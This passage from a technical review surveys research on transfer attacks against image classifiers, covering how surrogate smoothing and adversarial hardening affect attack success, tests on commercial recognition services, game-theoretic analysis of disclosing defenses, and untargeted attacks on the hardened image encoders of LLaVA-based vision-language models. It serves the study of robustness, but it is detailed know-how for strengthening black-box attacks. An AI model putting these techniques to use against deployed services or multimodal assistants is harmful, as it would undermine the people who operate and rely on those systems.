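The bound does not explain why adversarial training should turn the surrogate's gradients away from the target's. According to the slides that accompany *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, this "cannot be well-explained theoretically", but they offer an intuitive hypothesis. Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Adversarial examples lie close to that region but often outside it, and a larger training budget allows more of them to fall outside. Under this hypothesis, a heavily hardened surrogate's gradients differ from a standard target's because the two models have learned from different mixes of images.

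If a shift in the training data is the cause, other shifts should have the same effect. The researchers tested this with four common data augmentation methods, which alter training examples to improve accuracy. Cutout blanks out part of an image, and mixup blends two images and their labels. Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Label smoothing moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, followed by the success rate (%) of untargeted attacks against VGG-16 on ImageNette at 16/255.

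| Surrogate's training | Cosine | Success, weakest setting | Success, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 61.8 | 56.4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 35.8 | 19.3 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 43.9 | 29.3 |

All four methods lowered similarity on CIFAR-10, and stronger versions generally lowered it more. On ImageNette, cutout left similarity about the same, which fits its small effect on success there. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother on both datasets but still cut success by more than half, so smoothness evidently can't make up for a large loss of similarity.

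These results support the claim that a shift in training data lowers similarity. They are weaker evidence for the explanation about images outside the manifold, because the three methods that did the most damage all change the labels, which adversarial training does not. Cutout changes only the images, so it is the closest of the four to adversarial training, and it did the least damage.

The hypothesis also predicts that gradients should agree better when the surrogate and target are trained on the same altered data. They did for a VGG-16 target trained with mixup, where the gradient cosine similarity was 0.160 with a mixup surrogate and 0.038 with a standard one. But the mixup surrogate produced weaker attacks, with 54.4% untargeted success compared with 69.3% for the standard surrogate. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which may be why the better agreement didn't help.

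### Other ways to smooth a surrogate

If adversarial training helps by smoothing and hurts by shifting the training data, an attacker would do better to smooth the surrogate and leave the data alone. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* tests several ways to do this. Penalising curvature directly would require second derivatives, which are very expensive to compute, so two of the methods penalise first derivatives with respect to the pixels. Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss:

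$$L_{\text{IR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\|_2\Big]$$

Jacobian regularisation does the same with the gradients of the raw class scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, works on the network's weights $\theta$. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_2\le\rho}L(\hat\theta)$$

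The table gives untargeted success (%) against VGG-16 on ImageNette with plain projected gradient descent.

| Surrogate's training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.2 | 28.7 | 61.7 |
| Mild adversarial training | 14.7 | 52.1 | 96.5 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 21.0 | 62.5 | 94.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 26.3 | 68.5 | 95.0 |
| SAM | 22.8 | 58.7 | 91.4 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 26.9 | 72.5 | 98.1 |
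| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 32.7 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

At a budget of 16/255, mild hardening and the alternatives perform about equally well. At smaller budgets the alternatives are clearly better, and SAM with Jacobian regularisation more than doubles the success rate of mild hardening at 4/255. The ranking also depends on the dataset. SAM beat input-gradient regularisation in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost to it in 21 of 24 on ImageNette, although the input penalties produced smoother surrogates on both.

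Similarity to other models helps explain why the smoothest surrogate isn't always the best. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised the average cosine similarity with a standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, Jacobian regularisation raised it to 0.185, and the two together raised it to 0.219. Input-gradient regularisation left it almost unchanged. A surrogate can therefore become both smoother and more similar to other models. The trade-off between smoothness and similarity is specific to adversarial training, and an attacker who smooths a surrogate in another way may largely avoid it.

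It is unclear why SAM improves agreement. The researchers speculate that a network trained with SAM behaves somewhat like an average over many networks, so an attack on it resembles an attack on all of them.

Better surrogates also reduced the need for a better attack algorithm. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, plain projected gradient descent on a surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation fooled VGG-16 70.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for an attack with momentum on a standard surrogate. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, a single surrogate of this kind succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a group of surrogates made by training a standard network further and saving it at intervals.

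SAM may also help with transformers, which usually make poor surrogates. The researchers compared ordinary ViT surrogates with SAM versions of the same two architectures, using six convolutional targets and a budget of 16/255. With plain projected gradient descent, the SAM versions had untargeted success rates 11 to 32 percentage points higher in every case. SAM may not account for the whole gain, because the ordinary versions were pre-trained with heavy data augmentation, including mixup, while the SAM versions were trained from scratch. By the paper's account of augmentation, that difference alone should have helped the SAM versions.

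The simplest way to get a smoother surrogate may be to stop training early. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved CIFAR-10 surrogates after every pass through the training data and used the intermediate versions to build attacks. The models reached their lowest validation loss after 80 to 89 passes. In a test where the surrogate and target were both ResNet-18 networks, the strongest attacks came from surrogates trained for only about 20 to 40 passes, regardless of how long the target had been trained.

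At a budget of about 13/255, an attack with momentum built on the fully trained ResNet-18 cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 26.6%, and one built on the best intermediate version cut it to 5.6%. DenseNet-121's accuracy fell to 15.9% and 2.2%, respectively. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best version after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the same version was best against every target for all but one type of attack, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own models.

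The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With a MobileNetV2 surrogate, stopping early made the attack slightly worse against three of five targets. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the benefit to lower curvature and to gradients that other models share more widely. They identified much the same two properties as the later bound in *TRS*, but in a different way.

### Tests on commercial services

The tests on commercial image-recognition services also included these other surrogates. The table shows untargeted success (%) at a budget of 8/255, half the budget at which mild hardening had helped on all three services.

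| Surrogate's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| Cutmix | 8.0 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training, level 1 | 9.6 | 38.2 | 35.0 |
| Adversarial training, level 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
| SAM | 10.2 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 10.4 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 11.0 | 54.2 | 55.8 |

At 8/255, SAM with input-gradient regularisation did best on Baidu and Alibaba, and on Amazon it came just behind SAM with Jacobian regularisation, which reached 11.4%. At 16/255 it did best on all three services, reaching 93.4% on Alibaba. Level 5 hardening did worse than no hardening on all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it roughly matched the standard surrogate on Baidu and beat it on the other two. The theory predicts a change in this direction, because a heavily hardened surrogate is very smooth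 but has poor similarity, and smoothness matters more when the budget is large. The differences on Amazon at 8/255 are too small to mean much.

Mao, Fu and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from their own large study of commercial services. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, they found that the properties of surrogates interact chaotically and that an attacker can find a good surrogate only by trial and error. The later tests used Mao and colleagues' code, so the way images were sent to the services probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

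Pooling results from mild and heavy hardening could hide the benefit of mild hardening. Averaging levels 1 and 5 in the table gives 8.7% on Amazon and 30.2% on Baidu, almost the same as the standard surrogate's 9.4% and 30.0%, though an advantage remains on Alibaba. Other factors, such as the choice of images, could also explain why a test finds no benefit. The later tests used surrogates trained on only ten classes, and the benefit might be smaller for a broader range of pictures.

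### Shared features as a rival explanation

According to the feature account of Springer and colleagues, mild hardening removes features peculiar to the surrogate, and heavy hardening also removes features the target still uses. A small made-up example shows that this could make attacks on the target first stronger and then weaker, even without differences in smoothness. Suppose every network is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of features and its curvature is zero. If the length of the change to the input is limited, the attack's effect on the target is proportional to the cosine between the surrogate's weights and the target's.

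Suppose the target gives weight 1 to a sturdy feature, 1 to a somewhat fragile one, and 2 to a very fragile one that the surrogate doesn't use. A standard surrogate gives the same weights to the first two features and 2 to a very fragile feature that the target doesn't use. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.33. Mild hardening cuts the surrogate's weight on its very fragile feature to 0.5, which raises the cosine to 0.54. Heavy hardening leaves the surrogate with only the sturdy feature, and the cosine falls to 0.41.

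The two explanations overlap. A network that relies less on fragile features responds less to small changes in the image, so its loss is often smoother too. When the training budget is very small, adversarial training and input-gradient regularisation impose nearly the same penalty. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that the gradients of networks hardened by adversarial training agreed especially well with those of networks trained with either input penalty. The paper attributes this to the direct pressure that all three methods place on the input, but we would also expect it if all three steered networks towards the same features. The success of the other smoothing methods therefore doesn't refute the feature account.

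The explanations disagree about what happens to gradient similarity under mild hardening. In the linear example it rises, which is the whole reason the attack improves, but in the measurements it falls slightly or stays level. At level 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the hardened surrogate's gradients and those of a standard VGG-16 was 0.139, compared with 0.141 for the standard surrogate. This counts against the simplest version of the feature account. However, these measurements describe the gradient at the clean image, which determines only the first step of an attack. Springer and colleagues compared the models' internal representations after the whole search and found that mild hardening made the attack's effects on surrogate and target more alike. Measuring gradients along the search path would be a fairer test.

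The two explanations also lead to different predictions for small attack budgets. If mild hardening works by reducing curvature, its advantage should fade as the budget shrinks, because the curvature term in the bound falls with the square of the budget. If it works by concentrating the attack on shared features, some advantage should remain at any budget. The results on ImageNette are mixed. At a budget of 4/255, mild hardening raised untargeted success only from 11.2% to 14.7% against VGG-16, but from 7.6% to 15.3% against MobileNetV2. Curvature alone gives no reason to expect such a difference between two targets attacked with the same images.

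Smoothness is a property of the surrogate alone, so any difference between targets has to come from gradient similarity or from the targets themselves. Attacks on transformers benefited from heavier hardening than attacks on convolutional networks did. On the feature account, this is because the two designs share mainly sturdy features. The smoothness account could also explain it if, as hardening increased, the surrogate's gradients stayed similar to a transformer's after they had stopped being similar to a convolutional network's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* used only convolutional networks as its main targets, so its measurements don't settle whether this happens.

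## Matching the surrogate's hardening to the target's

Heavy hardening makes a surrogate worse at attacking standard models, but some deployed models are heavily hardened themselves, and against those a hardened surrogate usually produces stronger attacks than a standard one. An attacker who knows that a target is hardened therefore has a reason to harden the surrogate too, and a developer who announces a defense may be giving that attacker useful information.

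### Early evidence

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that attacks on small CIFAR-10 networks transferred better when the surrogate and target were either both hardened or both standard. They trained a standard and an adversarially trained 20-layer ResNet as targets, then trained a second copy of each from different starting weights as surrogates. The attack took many small steps within a budget of 16/255. The hardened target kept 55.8% accuracy against examples from the standard surrogate but only 28.5% against examples from the hardened one. The standard target kept 2.7% against examples from the standard surrogate and 60.1% against examples from the hardened one. Na and colleagues' explanation is that the changes an attack makes to the images are more alike when they come from two hardened networks.

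Matching weakened an attack that takes one large step. The hardened target kept 82.7% accuracy against one-step examples from the hardened surrogate, but only 66.7% against those from the standard one. Na and colleagues suggest that adversarial training turns the gradient at the clean image, which is the only gradient a one-step attack uses, towards weaker adversarial examples.

In the same year, Mądry and colleagues tested more pairings of surrogate and target, using independently trained networks of the same wide design. The table gives the accuracy (%) that each target kept under a seven-step attack at 8/255. "One-step" networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, and "multi-step" networks trained on ones made with projected gradient descent.

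| Target | Clean images | Standard surrogate | One-step surrogate | Multi-step surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
| One-step | 90.3 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| Multi-step | 87.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 |

Every target was most vulnerable to attacks crafted on a surrogate trained in the same way. The kind of hardening also mattered, since attacks from a one-step surrogate worked no better against the multi-step target than attacks from a standard one. Even attacks from a matched surrogate did limited damage to the multi-step target, leaving it with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when the same attack had white-box access.

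*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) found that attacks built on its own hardened CIFAR-10 network were the strongest against both standard and hardened targets, and noted that an attacker could gain by hardening the surrogate first. That network had trained against a single change applied to every image, which is a weaker attack than a change computed for each image. Its hardening may therefore have been mild enough to make attacks built on it stronger against standard targets as well.

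### Nine attacks and 181 models

In most of these tests, the surrogate was closely related to the target. Fenaux and colleagues (AAMAS, May 2026) asked whether matching still helps when the two models have little in common. They took standard models from public collections and hardened ones from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. Of the 181 models, 18 served as surrogates and 163 as targets. The CIFAR-10 targets were 12 standard and 66 hardened models, and the ImageNet targets were 68 standard and 17 hardened.

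The experiments used nine untargeted attacks at RobustBench's budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. One was AutoAttack, which is normally run with white-box access to the model being tested but here was run on the surrogate. The standard surrogates were those used in each attack's original paper, or a default set if the paper named none. The hardened surrogates were the least robust, median and most robust RobustBench models.

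The table gives the targets' mean error rate (%) over the nine attacks. This rate includes mistakes the targets make without any attack, which the "No attack" column shows separately.

| Targets | No attack | Standard surrogate | Least robust hardened | Median hardened | Most robust hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.98 | 77.41 | 20.70 | 26.83 | 28.21 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.28 | 14.82 | 19.43 | 21.28 | 20.55 |
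| ImageNet, standard | 24.22 | 57.43 | 29.58 | 32.38 | 31.97 |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.34 | 30.04 | 31.75 | 32.56 | 32.72 |

Standard surrogates were far better against standard targets, and all three hardened surrogates were better against hardened targets. But choosing the wrong type of surrogate weakens the attack much more when the target is standard. On CIFAR-10, using even the best hardened surrogate against a standard target reduces the error the attack causes by 49 points, while using a standard surrogate against a hardened target reduces it by about 6. On ImageNet, the reductions are 25 points and less than 3.

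Differences in architecture and training could also explain part of this. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) had already run a more controlled test on ImageNet at 4/255. For attacks that need a single surrogate, it used a standard and a hardened version of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2. A few of its other attacks use groups of surrogates and also query the target. Against a standard ResNet-50, the average success rate was 35 points higher with standard surrogates than with hardened ones, but hardened surrogates were ahead by 6.4 points against hardened targets. Because the two studies agree, architecture is unlikely to explain the reversal.

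Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of hardened targets were closer to those of hardened surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the two hardened models differed greatly in architecture and size. Heavy hardening turns a model's gradients away from those of standard models, but it seems to turn them in a direction that hardened models partly share.

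Both studies used surrogates hardened to benchmark strength, so their results are compatible with the finding that mildly hardened surrogates produce stronger attacks on standard targets. Their results fit less well with the work of Awad and colleagues, who worked at 16/255 and report that hardened surrogates are better more generally.

### Three attacks that break the pattern

An attack called LGV worked well on standard targets even when it used a hardened surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues measured 95.48% error from the most robust surrogate, close to the 98.43% from standard surrogates. No other attack got above 33% from that robust surrogate. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further with a high learning rate and saves a series of versions during this training. Fenaux and colleagues suspected that the extra training undoes the hardening.

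Djilani and colleagues ran LGV's extra training on a hardened WideResNet-101-2 and tested ten of the resulting versions with white-box attacks. All ten had 0% accuracy. They also tested ten versions made by GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the network's internal connections without retraining it. Those kept 51.5% accuracy on average. LGV is therefore not much of an exception, since its surrogate is no longer hardened when the attack begins. This fits the results on hardened CIFAR-10 targets, where LGV produced 16.08% error from the most robust surrogate, close to the 15.34% from standard surrogates and well below what the stronger attacks achieved.

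BIA and SSAH are exceptions in the other direction. On ImageNet, both did slightly better against hardened targets with standard surrogates than with any hardened surrogate. They were also the weakest attacks in the study. BIA raised the error of hardened ImageNet targets by 0.95 points with standard surrogates and lowered it by 0.20 points with the median hardened surrogate. Differences this small are weak evidence about which surrogate to choose, and an attacker would have no reason to use either method here.

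### What tests with standard surrogates miss

Researchers usually benchmark transfer attacks only with standard surrogates. To estimate how much this understates the danger to hardened models, Fenaux and colleagues compared the best attack from each kind of surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a standard surrogate, OPS, added 4.61 points to the error of hardened targets. The best attack from the median hardened surrogate, VNI-FGSM, added 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much.

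The ratio compares added error between two different attacks. For VNI-FGSM alone, the increase is larger, from 3.40 points to 17.19, because it gains more from a hardened surrogate than OPS does. The increase in total error is more modest, from 16.89% to 29.47%. Hardened CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of images correctly under the strongest attack in the study.

On ImageNet, OPS from a standard surrogate added 3.67 points, and VNI-FGSM from the median hardened surrogate added 8.07, or 2.20 times as much. Fenaux and colleagues report a ratio of 2.15 because they use the attacker's expected result in a game where the defender sometimes deploys a standard model. A developer who tested a hardened classifier only with attacks from standard surrogates would see a drop of a few points on either dataset and could easily conclude that transfer attacks hardly affect it.

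### How close the match has to be

Fenaux and colleagues concluded from a separate test that a hardened surrogate's robustness matters little. They ranked the remaining hardened CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used each model drawn to attack all the other hardened CIFAR-10 models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5.

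This is weak evidence that robustness makes no difference. With ten surrogates, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the main experiment, the least robust of the three hardened surrogates did worst against hardened targets with five attacks (Admix, AutoAttack, OPS, PGN and VNI-FGSM) on both datasets. Only one model represented each rank, so something other than robustness may have made that surrogate worse. The results do indicate that picking the most robust model available does not guarantee the best transfer. The median surrogate had a higher average than the most robust one on CIFAR-10 and a lower average on ImageNet, by less than a point in each case.

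The type of hardening may matter more than its strength. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran 11 attack methods on each of 24 public CIFAR-10 models and compared the 264 resulting sets of image changes. They grouped the models by training: standard, adversarial with a limit on the change to each pixel value, adversarial with a limit on the overall length of the change, and training to withstand ordinary image corruption. Within each of the two adversarially trained groups, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24, clearly higher than between groups. A model they trained to resist attacks from one surrogate in the per-pixel group gained little protection against attacks from the length-limited group. An attacker who knows which kind of adversarial training a target has had might therefore do better with a surrogate trained the same way, as the results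 for the one-step and multi-step networks of 2017 also suggest.

Some targets are only partly hardened. One of the models that Djilani and colleagues attacked blends the outputs of a hardened and a standard network to keep accuracy high on clean images. It ranked second on RobustBench for robustness to white-box attacks, but VNI-FGSM attacks built on a standard surrogate fooled it 2.48% of the time. The same attacks fooled Swin-L, a fully hardened model at the top of the ranking, 0.64% of the time, and a hardened ResNet-18 near the bottom 1.35% of the time. All three rates are low, but their order suggests that the standard network makes the blend more vulnerable to attacks from standard surrogates.

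### The choice as a game

If matching helps, each side's best choice depends on the other's. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The defender deploys either a standard or a hardened model, and the attacker builds the attack on either a standard or a hardened surrogate. Neither knows the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the target's average error rate. These are the payoffs (%) for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, with the median model as the hardened surrogate:

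| | Standard target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. If both sides use hardened models, the error rate is 36.41%, and the defender could lower it to 34.84% by switching to a standard model. The attacker would then switch to a standard surrogate, raising it to 58.16%. The defender would return to a hardened model, lowering it to 30.01%, and the attacker would return to a hardened surrogate, bringing it back to 36.41%.

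The way out is for both players to choose at random with the right odds. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender deploys a standard model. The attacker can't exploit the defender's odds if both surrogates give the same expected payoff:

$$58.16\,p+30.01(1-p)=34.84\,p+36.41(1-p)$$

This gives $p=6.40/29.72\approx 0.215$. Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker uses a standard surrogate. The defender is indifferent between the two targets when

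$$58.16\,q+34.84(1-q)=30.01\,q+36.41(1-q)$$

which gives $q=1.57/29.72\approx 0.053$. These odds form a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender uses a standard model 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses a hardened surrogate 94.7% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%.

On CIFAR-10, the same attack with a hardened surrogate causes 29.82% error on standard targets and 29.47% on hardened ones. The defender does better with a hardened model whichever surrogate the attacker picks. The attacker therefore always uses a hardened surrogate, and neither side has a reason to randomise.

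### What it costs to disclose a defense

Fenaux and colleagues measure how much openness hurts the defender. The defender now commits to one kind of model and announces it before the attacker chooses a surrogate, an arrangement economists call a Stackelberg game. In the ImageNet example, announcing a standard model would lead to 58.16% error and announcing a hardened one to 36.41%, so the defender announces a hardened model. The error rate is 0.34 points higher than in the secret game.

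The cost is small because it is the product of two small numbers. In secret, the defender uses a standard model 21.5% of the time, and each time this happens against a hardened surrogate, error is lower by $36.41-34.84=1.57$ points. Disclosure takes that benefit away:

$$0.215\times 1.57\approx 0.34$$

Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases. In those cases, the average loss was 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. The largest loss was 1.04 points, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but an attacker would not choose AutoAttack against a hardened CIFAR-10 model because VNI-FGSM does more damage. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose both the method and the surrogate, the defender lost nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

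Figures this small are sensitive to how the game is set up. Replacing the median surrogate with the least robust one raises the defender's loss from disclosure for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet from 0.34 to 0.53 points. How errors are counted matters even more. From a hardened surrogate, VNI-FGSM adds 10.62 points of error to standard ImageNet targets and 8.07 to hardened ones. Standard targets have the lower total error only because they make fewer mistakes without an attack. If the payoffs counted only the error that the attack adds, a hardened model would be the defender's best choice whatever the attacker did, and disclosure would not hurt the defender. The same is true of seven of the 11 cases in which disclosure hurts the defender under the original payoffs. Those payoffs are reasonable because defenders care about total error, but much of the benefit of secrecy in this game comes from the better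 clean accuracy of standard models.

The defender's loss also depends on what it can announce. Fenaux and colleagues allow only a commitment to one kind of model. If the defender instead published the odds of 21.5% and still drew the model for each input in secret, the attacker's best reply would yield the same 36.07% as before, because those odds make both surrogates equally good. The loss therefore comes entirely from giving up the random choice.

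Disclosure could matter much more against an attacker who has not worked out the equilibrium. In the ImageNet example, an attacker who thinks a standard and a hardened target equally likely would pick the standard surrogate, which gives an expected error of 44.1%, over the hardened one, which gives 35.6%. If the target is hardened, the attack then produces 30.01% error. An attacker who knew the target was hardened would use the hardened surrogate and produce 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error by 6.4 points, almost 20 times its effect at equilibrium. The equilibrium effect is small partly because the attacker there already expects a hardened target most of the time.

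Fenaux and colleagues name Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that publicise their defenses, and they argue that concealing a defense can improve security. They test only image classifiers, and the only information they consider is whether the model is hardened. They do not test what an attacker gains from knowing the details of a defense, or what users and outside researchers lose when a company hides a defense.

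A defender can also train specifically against transfer attacks instead of relying on secrecy. Sitawarin and colleagues began with a similar game, in which the attacker chose among four public surrogates and the defender chose among four models, each trained to resist attacks from one of the surrogates. The best secret mixture of the four models gave the defender an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates kept between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending on which surrogate the attacker used.

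Their finished defense, PubDef, follows the same idea, and they scored it against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and picks the most damaging of the 264 attacks. On ImageNet it kept 63.0% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, and its accuracy on clean images was less than two points below that of a standard model. But PubDef assumes that attackers use public models and can't train their own surrogates. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero, so the defender still has to keep the weights secret.

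## When large perturbations make transfer look stronger than it is

In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that hardened surrogates produce stronger attacks on both standard and hardened targets. In the tests at benchmark budgets, however, hardened surrogates did far worse than standard ones against standard targets. Awad and colleagues used a larger budget of 16/255. A paper from July 2026 argues that untargeted attacks of that size can succeed by degrading the image, without exploiting any weakness the models share.

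### Hardened surrogates against every kind of target

Awad and colleagues hardened 36 architectures at a perturbation budget of 2/255, using a form of adversarial training that saves compute by updating the image and the weights from the same gradient computation. Testing every pairing would have taken too much compute, so they chose four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets. They used a standard and a hardened version of each, which gives 32 pairs for each combination of training types. They used every surrogate to attack the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class.

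The attack, called MIG, is untargeted. Instead of the gradient at the current image, it uses an average of gradients along a path that starts from a black image $b$ and gradually brightens to the current image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This integrated gradient uses $s=20$ points on the path to estimate how much pixel value $i$ contributes to the surrogate's output $f$. MIG adds up these estimates across steps, as momentum does, and uses the sign of the total to move each pixel value.

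The table gives the targets' average accuracy (%) before and under attack. The last column gives the drop as a share of the original accuracy.

| Surrogate | Target | No attack | Under attack | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 64.3 | 13.16 | 51.2 | 80 |
| Hardened | Standard | 78.3 | 26.58 | 51.7 | 66 |
| Standard | Hardened | 64.3 | 48.09 | 16.2 | 25 |
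| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.88 | 45.4 | 58 |

Attacks from a hardened surrogate lower the accuracy of hardened and unhardened targets by about the same number of points. Awad and colleagues conclude that these attacks do the most damage to hardened targets because they compare accuracies under attack, which are 13.16% for hardened targets and 26.58% for unhardened ones. But hardened targets start 14 points lower, which accounts for about the whole difference. They do lose a larger share of their correct answers.

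Clean accuracy does not affect the comparison between surrogates, because hardened and standard surrogates attack the same targets. Hardened surrogates lead by 34.9 points against hardened targets and by 6.3 points against standard ones. The 34.9-point lead is further evidence for matching the surrogate to the target. Only the 6.3-point lead conflicts with the tests at benchmark budgets, and it is much less certain.

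Standard surrogates did better than hardened ones in 5 of the 32 pairs with standard targets, mostly where the surrogate and target came from the same architecture family. The surrogate's architecture also mattered more than whether it was hardened. Attacks from the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the average accuracy of standard targets to 22.8%, while attacks from the hardened versions of the other surrogates reduced it to between 23.6% and 34.9%.

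Some of the 6.3 points may come from other differences in training. Awad and colleagues trained their hardened convolutional networks without data augmentation and decided when to stop based on the loss on clean validation images. Heavy augmentation can make a surrogate worse and early stopping can make it better, so both choices may have favoured the hardened versions.

Their explanation is close to the shared-feature account, and they illustrate it with a picture of an ostrich. The hardened DenseNet-121's integrated gradients highlight the head, body and legs, while the standard version's are spread over feather texture and background.

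### The distortion objection

If an attack destroys what a picture shows, many models will misclassify it even if they share no weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can't distinguish this from real transfer. The field has already been moving to smaller budgets for a related reason. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that 16/255 has become relatively easy for strong attacks, and adopts 4/255 as its main setting. Larger changes were also easier to detect in that paper's tests, where a detector ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time at 16/255 and 86% at 4/255.

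*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes stricter protocols, mainly an untargeted attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Another protocol keeps the budget at 16/255 but requires the attack to make the model predict a chosen wrong class, which simply spoiling the image would rarely do. The paper also tests transfer between standard and hardened versions of the same architecture, to check whether sharing an architecture is enough for attacks to transfer. Each test generally uses 500 inputs.

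Some targets resist even white-box attacks, so a low transfer rate may only mean that the target is robust. The paper therefore also reports a normalised success rate:

$$\text{nTASR}=\frac{\text{success of the transferred attack on the target}}{\text{success of a white-box attack on the same target}}$$

The next table compares four attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 under the different protocols. The transfer columns give average success (%) on three other standard architectures, and the last column gives targeted success on the surrogate itself.

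| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted on surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

These large drops don't prove that distortion produced the higher figures, because a smaller budget weakens every attack, including white-box ones. On a hardened ResNet-50, white-box success fell from 88.2% at 16/255 to 32.2% at 4/255. AWT and BFA mostly failed as targeted attacks on the surrogate itself, so there was little to transfer. The attacks on classifiers also ran for only ten steps, compared with 300 in the targeted experiments of Springer and colleagues.

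The PGD row (plain projected gradient descent) is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 spoils an image by itself. PGD was allowed changes of that size, yet it fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time, so the surrogate must affect what the change does.

With a hardened Swin-B as surrogate, the same plain attack at 16/255 fooled standard models 78.5% of the time. When the paper used a hardened ResNet-50 to attack a standard ResNet-50 at 4/255, the success rate was only 5.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of perturbation size, because the surrogates have different architectures and the 78.5% is an average over four targets, including the standard Swin-B, which the attack fooled 95.6% of the time. The closest comparison is the Swin-B attack on the standard ResNet-50 alone, which succeeded 79.0% of the time, but the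 surrogate's architecture still differs along with the budget.

A separate experiment on vision-language models changes only the budget. In these systems, an image encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model uses to answer questions about it. All the systems used the same language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with either the standard CLIP encoder or one of three hardened encoders of the same design (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP). The table gives the success rates (%) of untargeted attacks, with a range where there are several pairs.

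| Surrogate | Target | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Hardened encoder | 0.0–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Hardened encoder | CLIP | 0.8–2.4 | 28.2–31.0 |
| Hardened encoder | Another hardened encoder | 6.0–11.8 | 23.8–34.8 |
| CLIP | Itself (white-box) | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Hardened encoder | Itself (white-box) | 12.8–13.8 | 33.2–35.8 |

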